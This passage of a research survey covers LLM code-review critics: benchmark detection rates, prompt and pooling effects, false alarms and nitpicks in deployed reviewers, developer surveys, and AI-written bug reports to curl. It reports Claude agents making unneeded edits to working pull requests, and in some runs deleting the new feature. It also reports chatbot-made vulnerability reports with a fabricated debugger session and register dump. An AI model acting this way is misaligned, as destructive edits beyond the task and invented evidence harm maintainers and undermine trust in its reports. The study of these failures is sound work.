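| One review, standard prompt | 57.3% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | 62.7% | 4.6 | $1.59 |
| One review, revised by a second agent | 59.6% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 60.8% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 62.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 59.8% | 3.4 | $6.24 |
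| One agent directing several sub-agents | 58.5% | 3.6 | $6.44 |

Changing the prompt helped as much as merging five reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. This suggests that the standard prompt was making Sol leave out real bugs it had already identified as possible. The same change raised the scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by about five or six points each. Opus 5 already wrote long reviews, and its score fell slightly, from 71.9% to 71.2%, while its average number of findings rose from 6.3 to 10.0. Even when its first ten findings were counted, Opus 5 identified only one or two more known bugs per 100 reviews, while writing about 380 more findings.

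The study measures only recall, so false claims don't directly lower a reviewer's score. McAleese and colleagues found that longer CriticGPT critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. The comprehensive prompt could also have produced more invented bugs here, and these wouldn't change any number in the table, except perhaps by pushing a real bug out of the first five places.

Three reviews by different models did no better than three by the same model. This is a little surprising, because one might expect different models to miss different bugs. But the gap was only one percentage point, or about ten of the 1,000 tasks, and the mixed group included GPT-5.5, which was slightly weaker than Sol alone.

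Other studies of pooling seem to disagree, partly because they combine reviews differently. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that single reviews varied from run to run, and that merging up to ten of them with another model call improved F1, by as much as 43.67% according to Dong. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) instead kept every finding from either of two models, and F1 fell from 36.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone to between 30.4% and 33.3% for the pairs.

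The latter study reports that recall fell too, which is impossible if the pair keeps everything Haiku found. The columns for precision and recall are probably swapped. If so, recall rose from 48.6% to between 62.7% and 69.4%, and precision fell from 29.3% to between 19.5% and 22.6%. The models would then have found many different bugs, contrary to the study's explanation that they mostly detect the same ones, but also added enough unmatched comments to cancel the benefit in F1.

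Running a reviewer several times makes it possible to choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, by changing how many runs must agree on a finding. In PROBE, on average only 57% of the findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna run appeared in another. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs raised precision from about 7% to 10.5%. With another model, Muse Spark 1.3, keeping every finding from five runs raised recall from 15.9% to 26.7%. Requiring agreement can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The precision figures also count any real bug that maintainers hadn't fixed as an error.

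The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, also affects the results. CRBugBench found that Copilot CLI outperformed Claude Code with both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. With Opus 5, Claude Code started an average of nine sub-agents per review, which sharply raised the cost, while Copilot CLI started none. The choice of harness also made a large difference in Li and colleagues' tests on AACR-Bench. Specialised harnesses can raise or lower recall. On the security benchmark, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered it by 8.3 points, mostly by reporting nothing, and Anthropic's Defending Code raised it by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, while writing more findings.

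### What one known defect can measure

CR-Bench-v2, by Pereira and colleagues, also gives each pull request one known defect. The best systems tested on it found only about a third of the defects. The full benchmark has 584 tasks made from the repair tasks of SWE-bench. The researchers tested systems on 174 of them, which came from SWE-bench Verified.

Although each task comes with a repository, most of the systems couldn't search it. The researchers tested four models in two setups. In the first, the model wrote one review from the pull request's title, description and diff. In the second, called Reflexion, the model was also told to reread the diff, look for bugs it had missed and revise its review. Neither setup used tools or ran code. Only Gemini Code Assist, whose design Google doesn't disclose, might have looked at other files.

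| System | Known defects found, one review | Known defects found, Reflexion | "Useful" comments, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |

The low scores may also reflect mistakes in the tasks. Like CRBugBench, CR-Bench-v2 uses `git blame` to find the pull request behind a bug, but it has no separate check that this pull request introduced the bug. CRBugBench's check rejected 37% of its pairings of bugs with pull requests. If the same share of CR-Bench-v2's pairings were wrong, a critic that found every real defect would score 63%, and one that scored 33% would have found about half of them. The true share of wrong pairings could be lower, because CR-Bench-v2 keeps only repairs that lead back to a single pull request.

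One of the paper's examples shows how such a mistake could happen. The known bug is a crash when Django, a web framework, deletes a database index. A review comment on the pull request that supposedly introduced the bug objects to set literals and dictionary comprehensions "used throughout this PR". The pull request may therefore have been a general syntax update that touched the faulty code without causing the crash. If so, its reviewers should not have been expected to report the bug.

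When each task has one known defect, the detection rate shows how often the critic finds that defect, but not whether its other comments are valid. In 100 CRBugBench reviews, Opus 5 wrote about 627 findings, and about 77 of the reviews identified the known bug within their first ten findings. If each of those reviews identified it only once, around 550 findings remain. Precision would be 12% if all of the remaining findings were false and 87% if 85% of them were valid, but recall would be the same in both cases.

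Pereira and colleagues tried to fill this gap with their usefulness rate, but it depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of the comments in GPT-5 mini's Reflexion reviews useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 41.7% of the same comments useful. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered just as much. For GPT-5.2's single reviews, DeepSeek's usefulness rate was 77.8% with the main prompt, 41.1% with a "strict" one and, oddly, 15.4% with a "lenient" one. The detection rate varied only from 21.8% to 29.3%. Judges are evidently much more consistent at recognising a specific bug than at rating whether a comment is useful.

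PROBE used a more demanding check, in which a panel of agents tried to prove each reported bug by writing code that triggered it on realistic input. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no known bug, excluding inconclusive cases. A researcher graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that neither had called inconclusive. For three of the nine models, only 64% to 73% of all findings were valid, so critics differ considerably in how often they make false claims, even when their precision against the known bugs is similarly low.

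Many valid findings may still be unimportant to the code's maintainers. Paina and colleagues used the rate at which maintainers had been fixing old bugs to estimate that more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings would remain unfixed for at least ten years. The agents reported local errors, such as a wrong comparison, about twice as often as maintainers fixed them. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support.

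### Correct changes

Measuring false alarms directly requires changes without a known bug. The security benchmark pairs each vulnerable change with a repaired version. Its judge never credited an agent with finding the removed flaw in the repaired code, but this doesn't show that agents stopped reporting it, because the judge credits a finding only if the flaw is still in the code. An agent that wrongly reported the old flaw would get the same result as one that didn't mention it. The researchers note that agents often write nearly identical findings for the two versions.

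*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports bleaker results than CRBugBench. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished implementations in real projects were correct, without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53% of the time. Many of the faulty implementations had already passed tests written by the agent that produced them, so the easiest errors were probably already gone. Hidden tests determined which code was correct, and some may have required details that the written specification left unclear, as in the short exercises. Even so, a result this close to chance means that a critic can list plausible bugs and still be unreliable at judging whether code is correct.

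Agents that can edit code can damage working code by acting on a false alarm. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that needed no repair, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 changed the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When an external checker reported that there was nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the instruction to fix them implied that they needed fixing. A reviewer that only comments would do less harm, but the pull request's author would still have to work out that the comments were unnecessary.

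### Fixed test sets and live pull requests

CodeReviewBench tests whether review tools' results on a fixed set of changes match their results when programmers use them. Zhang and colleagues compared results on 50 expert-labelled pull requests with results on more than 500,000 public ones on GitHub. For the GitHub pull requests, they counted a tool's suggestion as correct if the developer later made a matching change. To measure recall, they took all the issues developers fixed after the review and calculated the share that the tool had raised.

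For the 11 tools in both sets, the rankings by precision agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), though the 95% interval is wide, from 0.12 to 0.94. The correlation was 0.53 for recall, which could be due to chance, and −0.05 for F1. A tool's F1 on the fixed set is therefore almost no help in predicting its F1 in live use.

The researchers attribute this to different ideas of what a critic should find. The experts listed every issue they considered valid, while developers fixed the ones that mattered to them at the time. On average, the tools' precision was about 1.5 times their recall on live pull requests, but only about 0.8 times on the fixed set. A tool that writes many comments can look good in one setting and mediocre in the other. Another factor may be that different teams choose different tools and the live tools don't review the same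 changes.

A developer's response is an imperfect measure of whether a comment is correct, because programmers can ignore a correct comment or fix the problem in a later pull request. Experts therefore examined 150 comments from the 11 tools. They judged that 60.7% identified a real issue at the time of the review, 22.7% were factually wrong, and most of the rest were only partly accurate. Tools whose comments more often identified real issues also tended to have higher live precision. The 22.7% figure is one of the few direct estimates of false claims by deployed reviewers, though it comes from a small sample and includes comments that weren't about bugs.

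The live data also show the tools changing during 2026. Between 16 February and 20 April, Zhang and colleagues detected eight sudden shifts in F1 across six tools. Five coincided with updates that the vendors had announced:

- CodeRabbit gained 5.2 points on 26 February, after changes to how it gathered context and reduced false positives.
- Qodo gained 6.1 points on 28 February with a new prompt and model.
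- Greptile gained 3.8 points on 18 March with a new engine and 4.5 points on 12 April, around the release of new security checks.
- Codex gained 4.1 points on 7 April, when OpenAI moved all reviews to an updated model.

The researchers had results on the fixed set from before and after five of the eight shifts, and all five moved in the same direction. The shifts came at different times for different tools, which suggests that vendors' own updates mattered more than any general improvement in language models. Most scores were otherwise stable, with a median monthly change of 1.8 points.

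An experiment on the fixed set supports that view for one design. The researchers built a simple reviewer with 11 specialised sub-agents and ran it with three combinations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each combination found 48 issues, or 35%, although they found different numbers on 34 of the 50 pull requests. The choice of model mattered much more for another reviewer, which sent the diff and some surrounding code to a model in a single call. Its recall varied by 15.4 points between models.

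None of the updates removed the difficulty with large changes. Across the live tools, recall fell from 59.9% on pull requests of at most 50 lines to 26.0% on those of 1,000 lines or more, while precision fell only from 66.9% to 56.7%. Recall may have dropped partly because a large change gives developers more to fix, so a tool that writes a similar number of comments covers a smaller share of it. But on CRBugBench, which has only one known bug to find per change, detection also became less likely as the diff grew.

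## Nitpicks in deployed review tools

The expert check for CodeReviewBench showed that some comments by deployed reviewers are wrong. Comments can also be true but waste the reader's time. Developers who see many of these may stop reading the tool's output, so companies that deploy reviewers have to decide which true comments to leave out.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained a reviewer as part of two OpenAI coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Most earlier systems had saved time by giving the model only a diff, perhaps with a little surrounding code.

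People graded several versions of the reviewer on recent commits to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. When it could search the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The team added both abilities at once, so it is unclear which helped more. In AACR-Bench, three automatically chosen snippets made almost no difference, but an agent can choose what to look up. Training the reviewer's model specifically for review then made its comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

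Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision, because people bypass a safety tool that is slow or noisy. They recommend that the automatic checks OpenAI uses while training models to write code do the opposite and catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes them somewhat oversensitive. CriticGPT's longer and shorter critiques had already shown the same trade-off between recall and precision.

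They express the value of showing a comment as a formula:

```text
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Let *p* be the chance that the comment is correct, *S* the time it saves if it is, *V* the time needed to check it, and *F* the further time lost if it is a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose the shop's missing `reverse=True` would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A warning about that bug is then worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being right (15 / 70). If each false alarm also makes developers trust the tool less, and that is as bad as losing another hour, the threshold rises to 58% (75 / 130).

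Suppose the suggestion to rename `n` to `limit` would save two minutes of confusion. Even if the comment is certainly true, its value is 2 − 5 = −3 minutes. Nitpicks are therefore a separate problem from hallucinated bugs, and making a critic more accurate does not remove them. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a complaint about a typo in a personal research notebook.

The formula values each comment separately, but the number of comments on a change can affect how much attention each one gets. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that developers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tended to ignore all of a tool's comments when there were too many. A nitpick can therefore do more harm than wasting the time it takes to read, because it may lead the developer to skip a serious warning on the same change.

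Pull request authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The share was 46% on pull requests that Codex had written by itself and 53% on those written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive, but a thumbs-up takes less effort than a code change, and many users never react. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining comments were wrong, how many were trivial and how many were ignored.

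### How developers answered CodeRabbit

Developers' replies to comments give some of that detail. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, a commercial review agent, in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers had replied to 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 opening comments, or 9%. The researchers classified 297 of the replies by hand and used GPT-5.1 to classify the rest.

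| What the developer did | Share of answered comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Started a discussion with colleagues | 7.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the code was a deliberate trade-off | 13.3% |
| Rejected it as a matter of preference | 10.3% |
| Rejected it as outside the pull request's purpose | 5.7% |
| Rejected it as already dealt with | 2.6% |

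Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered. They may have fixed many of the problems raised in the 91% they didn't answer, since someone who agrees with a comment has less reason to reply. They may also have ignored many of those comments, since nitpicks are easy to ignore. The instructions to GPT-5.1 probably also raised the rejection rate, because any reply that neither accepted the suggestion nor called on another person counted as a rejection, even if the developer was only asking whether the bot was sure.

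None of the categories is exactly "nitpick", but preference is the closest. In one case, CodeRabbit suggested replacing test lines about Portuguese holidays with a loop. The tool labelled its comment a nitpick, and the developer replied that the existing lines were readable enough. A deliberate trade-off can concern something more serious. Another developer declined to add error handling because the function was part of a prototype, but in a finished product that error handling could have prevented a crash.

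Lin and colleagues call 58.0% of the rejected comments invalid, but that group includes comments that were out of scope or already dealt with, which can be true. False alarms made up 43.3% of the rejections. The agent had misunderstood the code under review in 43.4% of these false alarms, and the design or behaviour of the system in another 43.0%. Only 10.3% were caused by code in another file that the agent couldn't see.

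The tool improved over the two years, mostly by making fewer invalid comments. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the share they rejected fell at the same rate. Among the rejections, the share that were valid but unwanted (trade-offs and preferences) rose by about 0.3 points a month. If the overall averages describe the middle of the period, invalid comments fell from about 39% of answered comments to 27%, while valid but unwanted ones stayed at 23% or 24%. This rough calculation suggests that better models reduced errors but did little to reduce valid comments that developers didn't want.

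### Labels and resolved threads

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian et al., 2024) studied a GPT-4 review bot at the home appliance maker Beko. Developers had to label every comment on a change before merging it. Of 1,408 labelled comments, they marked 73.8% "Resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% "Won't fix". Most of the rest were "Closed". "Won't fix" covered faulty comments and ones the developer couldn't act on, and "Closed" covered any other reason for leaving the code alone, so the labels don't separate wrong comments from trivial ones.

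The 73.8% is probably too high. Developers who wanted to merge had a reason to click "Resolved" even if they had changed nothing, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have done this. The researchers counted 157 commits that followed a comment by the bot or a human reviewer. The bot wrote an average of 3.65 comments per pull request. If each commit had addressed that many comments, the total would be about 570, well short of the 1,039 marked "Resolved". This comparison is approximate because the two counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests.

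After Beko introduced the bot, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two of the three projects and fell by about half in the third. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the company could have contributed. One developer complained that every fix triggered a new review and that the comments were often redundant.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments on Python projects on GitHub and counted a comment as resolved if someone marked its thread as resolved. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. About 88% of Codex's and Cursor's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Most of Copilot's other resolved comments dealt with documentation, alternative solutions and readability. Copilot's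 rate may therefore be higher because it raised easier issues.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, developers had accepted the suggestion anyway. They called 67 suggestions incorrect and defended the existing design in 112 cases, but dismissed only 11 comments as low-value. Developers who find a comment trivial probably seldom reply to say so.

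### BitsAI-CR: filtering for truth, then for use

Sun and colleagues built BitsAI-CR, a review tool with separate defences against false comments and useless ones. It had more than 12,000 weekly users at ByteDance. Its first stage, RuleChecker, is a language model trained to look for violations of 219 review rules. A second model, ReviewFilter, keeps or discards each comment, and a final step merges similar comments.

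ReviewFilter is meant to remove hallucinations, such as RuleChecker's recommendation to delete the underscore from the variable name `basicInfoInstantHome`, which has no underscore. In an offline test, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%, according to the results table, though the accompanying text gives slightly different precision figures. The judge in that test was the ByteDance model that both stages were trained from, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

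The researchers also tested whether the filter should give its verdict before or after its reasons. When the verdict came first, 77.1% of the comments it kept were correct, compared with 65.8% when the reasons came first. But the verdict-first filter also discarded far more comments, 55% against 30%, and kept fewer of the valid ones, so this result may not contradict the Verilog study, in which reasoning first made critics more accurate. ByteDance chose the verdict-first filter for its precision and its speed, 1.7 seconds per comment instead of 31.

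Checking that review comments are correct does not remove nitpicks. BitsAI-CR once flagged the number 100 in a Go program. The comment was correct under Go's coding standards, which discourage unexplained "magic numbers", but the developer gave it a thumbs-down. To find such comments, Sun and colleagues measured how often developers later changed a line the tool had flagged, which they call the Outdated Rate. If a rule's comments were usually correct but developers seldom changed the code, the team considered dropping the rule. After the team began removing weak rules, the rate for Go rose from about 20% to 26.7% within five weeks. The rate for comments by human reviewers at ByteDance was between 35% and 46%.

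The Outdated Rate is a poor guide to importance, as these results for individual categories show:

| Subject of the comment | Share of comments | Flagged code later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Null pointer error | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Magic number or string | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Spelling error | 8.0% | 31.5% |
| Algorithm or business logic error | 3.5% | 18.9% |
| Resource leak | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| SQL injection | 0.08% | 11.5% |

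Developers changed the code after a higher share of comments about spelling than about faulty logic or SQL injection, a flaw that can let an attacker read or alter a database. Many of the warnings about serious flaws may have been wrong, and there were too few about SQL injection to calculate a reliable rate. But a team that deleted rules based only on how often developers changed the code could lose an important warning while keeping the spellchecker. The cost saved in OpenAI's formula would favor keeping a rule that is seldom useful but occasionally prevents a disaster.

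### What acceptance measures

The five studies used different signs of acceptance, which accounts for some of the spread in their results:

| Study | Sign of acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Cihan and colleagues | The author chose the label "Resolved" | 73.8% |
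| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the thread as resolved | 54.8–72.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | Someone later changed a flagged line | 26.7% |

People also accept comments that hardly matter. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, in which some reviewed code by hand and others started from a review by ChatGPT Plus. Those who started from the model's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more low-severity problems than the people working alone, but no more high-severity ones. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, but the experiment still shows that a tool can have a high acceptance rate without helping reviewers find more high-severity bugs.

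Cynthia and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers acted on 73.7% of comments about matters such as structure, documentation and naming, and on 66.7% of comments about functional problems. They acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made edit and 64.6% of those that did not, perhaps because applying a small edit with one click can be quicker than explaining why it is unnecessary.

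Some of the accepted comments are wrong. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company. One said that some AI comments make no sense, but "superficially it might make sense and people go ahead and change ...", which introduces new problems. In all five studies, such a change could have counted as a success for the tool.

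### Why nitpicks persist

One explanation is that trivial remarks are safer. A critic that comments on a name is less likely to be wrong than one that alleges a race condition, so training that penalises false claims but not trivial ones will encourage nitpicking. The CodeRabbit data partly support this. Developers rejected 25.1% of comments on maintainability as invalid, compared with 35.1% of comments on functional problems. But safety can explain only part of the nitpicking, because comments on minor subjects are evidently often wrong too, and their advantage in precision isn't consistent. At ByteDance, comments on maintainability were slightly more precise than comments on code defects before the filter (58% against 54%) and slightly less precise after it (64% against 69%).

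Another explanation is that people disagree about what is trivial, which makes it harder to train a model to leave it out. CriticGPT's contractors disagreed more about nitpicks than about planted bugs, and the LLM judges in CR-Bench-v2 disagreed more about usefulness than about known defects. At Beko, 22 developers used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the importance of the issues the bot raised. Their answers were scattered, with eight choosing 3 and six choosing 2, but they had seen different comments, so taste alone doesn't explain the spread. None of these researchers tested whether a critic trained by raters who agreed more would nitpick less. OpenAI's dedicated training did reduce unimportant comments, so training can help despite the disagreement.

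The best-supported finding is that a comment's importance depends on the project. Beko used the same bot in every project, but code authors marked 55% of its comments "Resolved" in one and 90% in another. Some of that gap could come from different labelling habits. In the discussions Cynthia and colleagues read, a project's most active developers defended an intentional design in 29% of cases, compared with 17% for less active developers. The less active group called suggestions incorrect somewhat more often (19% against 11%). Developers may be able to spot a false claim from the code alone, but they need some history with the project to know that an odd choice was deliberate.

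Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers, of whom roughly half answered questions about AI review. Of those who did, 32% said that at least half the time AI reviews gave wrong feedback because they lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% said the same about missing code or documentation. Repository access can supply missing files but not unwritten conventions.

The way companies measure success may also help nitpicks persist. If a vendor tunes its reviewer to maximise the share of accepted comments, it can easily raise that share with spelling corrections that include a ready-made edit. The studies of acceptance make this plausible, but none of them tracked a tool while its makers tuned it that way.

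### Thresholds, filters and project rules

The simplest remedy is to tell the critic to report only serious problems. The review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* directs the model to issues that affect correctness and performance, among other things. Trębacz and colleagues tried instructions ranging from reporting only the most serious and certain problems to reporting every possible finding, and could trade recall for precision without retraining the model. However, a critic told to report only serious problems also leaves out real bugs that it rates as doubtful or minor, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did on CRBugBench under the standard prompt.

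Another approach is to learn from past rejections. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict whether a developer would reject a comment, so that a tool could withhold it. The best, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, flagged 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. Its F1 was 76%, only slightly higher than the score of about 72% that predicting rejection every time would get if developers rejected 56.3% of the test comments.

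At that rejection rate, the filter would withhold about 72 of every 100 comments. Developers would have rejected 49 of those and accepted the other 23. They would still reject about 7 of the 28 comments that remained. The review would be much cleaner, but it would lack about half of the comments that would have led to a change or a discussion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the lost comments were, which the rejection labels don't record.

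Teams can also write their preferences down. Codex reads an `AGENTS.md` file, in which a project can set its own guidelines and balance between precision and recall. CodeRabbit stores what it learns from users' feedback, though the steady share of valid but unwanted comments suggests this had a limited effect up to 2025. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents had used or seen reusable instructions that state a team's expectations. But 17% said that at least half the time, AI reviews repeated a mistake they had been told not to make. Written rules can also create new nitpicks. One developer told the researchers that agents sometimes enforced documented decisions more strictly than the team had intended.

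### Whether AI review eased the load

Newman and colleagues' survey from July and August 2026 is the largest test of whether AI review saves reviewers work. All four researchers worked at Microsoft, one as an intern. AI review was nearly universal at the company. Of the respondents, 82% had used it, and 93% had seen a bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Most thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

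None of the survey's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews, and people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. This is probably because developers with long queues are more inclined to seek help, but a survey taken at one time can't confirm it. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there was almost nobody to compare the others with. About 9% of the people invited took part.

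Faster reviews and fuller queues are compatible, because AI also writes much of the code that needs review. More than half of the respondents (56%) said keeping up had become harder since authors started using AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Pull requests had also grown. Poor comments add to the work:

- 54% said that at least half the time AI comments missed important issues.
- 53% said the same of comments that were too wordy or complex.
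- 42% said it of comments that were not worth leaving, such as nitpicks.
- 35% said it of comments that were inaccurate or incomplete.

Nitpicks were thus a somewhat more common complaint than inaccuracy. At ByteDance the two were about equally common, with 17 of 137 surveyed users complaining of correct but unnecessary comments and 15 of incorrect ones. Checking AI comments also takes time, and 89% of respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had checked whether those on other people's pull requests were valid or relevant.

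According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-written news article, Atlassian found that its review tool cut the median time to complete a pull request by 30.8% and the number of human comments by 35.6%. Atlassian was evaluating its own product, and the result was observational. The finding doesn't directly contradict the survey, since each pull request can move faster while reviewers face more of them.

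Developers in the survey ranked having authors run an AI review before asking a person to look as the most helpful AI strategy, and 69% had done this or seen it done. An author knows what the change is for and can dismiss a nitpick in seconds, whereas a reviewer has to work out whether it matters. The survey recorded only what people found helpful, so it doesn't show whether this shortens the review queue. One engineer let a review agent post comments by itself until colleagues complained that it was far too verbose. The engineer now runs it privately and sorts through its comments before passing any on.

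## Invented and real bugs in two large projects: curl and the Linux kernel

A company can switch off a review tool that wastes its developers' time, but open-source maintainers have less control because anyone can run a language model over public code and send them the results. The data-transfer tool curl received so many reports of invented bugs that it stopped paying for bug reports. By late 2026 reports of invented bugs had almost vanished, and the maintainers were overloaded with reports of real ones instead. The Linux kernel's developers have mostly dealt with their own LLM critic, which reviews changes before they are merged.

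### A report with nothing real in it

curl is a program and software library for moving data over the internet, with many billions of installations. The project used to pay for reports of vulnerabilities, from $500 for a minor one up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to the Linux news site LWN. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead maintainer, suspects that people sent in unchecked chatbot output for the money. Producing a report had become nearly free. If one in a hundred earned the minimum reward, each would be worth $5 on average to its sender, and the curl team would have to refute the other 99.

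Stenberg (2026) examined one of these reports in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report mentioned a bad function and described a crash. Its evidence included the contents of the processor's registers and a session from gdb, a debugger for pausing and inspecting a running program. But curl has no such function, the crash doesn't happen, and the debugger session and register contents were made up.

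Honest reporters often send the same kind of evidence, so a maintainer can't tell from the report alone whether a crash is real and has to try to reproduce it.

A made-up function is fairly easy to expose because a search of the source code won't find it. Other false reports were about calls to ordinary C functions such as `strcpy`, as Stenberg explained in the talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits in its destination, but a call to it is safe if earlier code has already checked the length. A single input that overflows proves the bug. To refute it, a maintainer has to follow every route by which text can reach the call, so a false claim can take longer to check than a true one.

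Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how the project handled security reports when it received three or four a week. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) Several of the security team's seven experienced maintainers usually worked on each report, asking the sender questions and trying out any code that came with it. This took from a few hours to several days. Crude reports of invented bugs were probably at the low end, since Stenberg says in the slides that better reports take longer. Even so, three people spending two hours each on four reports would use up 24 hours of skilled work a week.

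### The end of the bounty

Stenberg first tried to make reporters do their own research. A new form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. In January 2026, curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Some described real bugs, but none a vulnerability.

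The bounty closed on 1 February, according to Stenberg's April post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The project also stopped receiving reports through HackerOne, but returned to the platform in March. The number of reports then doubled again, but their quality had improved. In September 2025, Stenberg had described valid vulnerabilities as a small fraction of reports. By April 2026, the share was back to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's post.

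In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in the previous few months had still involved AI.

Ending the reward may have deterred the least careful senders, but it can't explain why good reports became so common. Dozens of other projects that Stenberg polled, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, had seen the same trend. Better models are the more likely cause, though nobody has separated the two effects.

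### AI findings that led to fixes

Some AI-assisted reports were good even at the height of the flood. When the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

The most productive source has been Aisle, a security company whose engineers run its AI tools on curl's code. Stenberg reported in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) that their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person had found in curl. He praised the findings as detailed and accurate, and credited the skilled people behind them as well as the tools. In September, Aisle also sent a list of 160 problems that it had classified as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, many with patches. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 25 September 2026 that the maintainers considered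 most of them genuine.

Aisle's results also show that an empty review is weak evidence that code has no bugs. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Aisle then ran its own system, sent 29 reports, and counted six new CVEs by 2 September. Fort was writing on the company's blog, but Stenberg's public posts confirm the empty results and the 29 reports. Anthropic later found a high-severity vulnerability in curl.

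### Forty-five claims, five vulnerabilities

After that discovery, curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. They came with reproducers, which are small programs or commands that make a fault appear. Stenberg (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The last column is approximate because it combines Stenberg's average for ordinary bugs earlier in the year with the April figure for vulnerabilities.

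| Verdict | OSS Scanner's claims | Other reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 (11%) | 15–16% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) | about 43% |
| Neither | 4 (9%) | about 41% |

OSS Scanner's reports were thus much more likely than others to describe a real bug. The 41% in the last column may not all be invented, since people who run the same tools often report the same bug, and the maintainers may count duplicates separately.

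The reproducers probably explain part of the low error rate, because they confirm that the reported behaviour occurs. But they can't show that the behaviour is wrong or that an attacker could exploit it. Three of the four failed claims were not bugs. The fourth came with a suggested patch that would have replaced curl's correct method with one that introduced the vulnerability the claim warned about.

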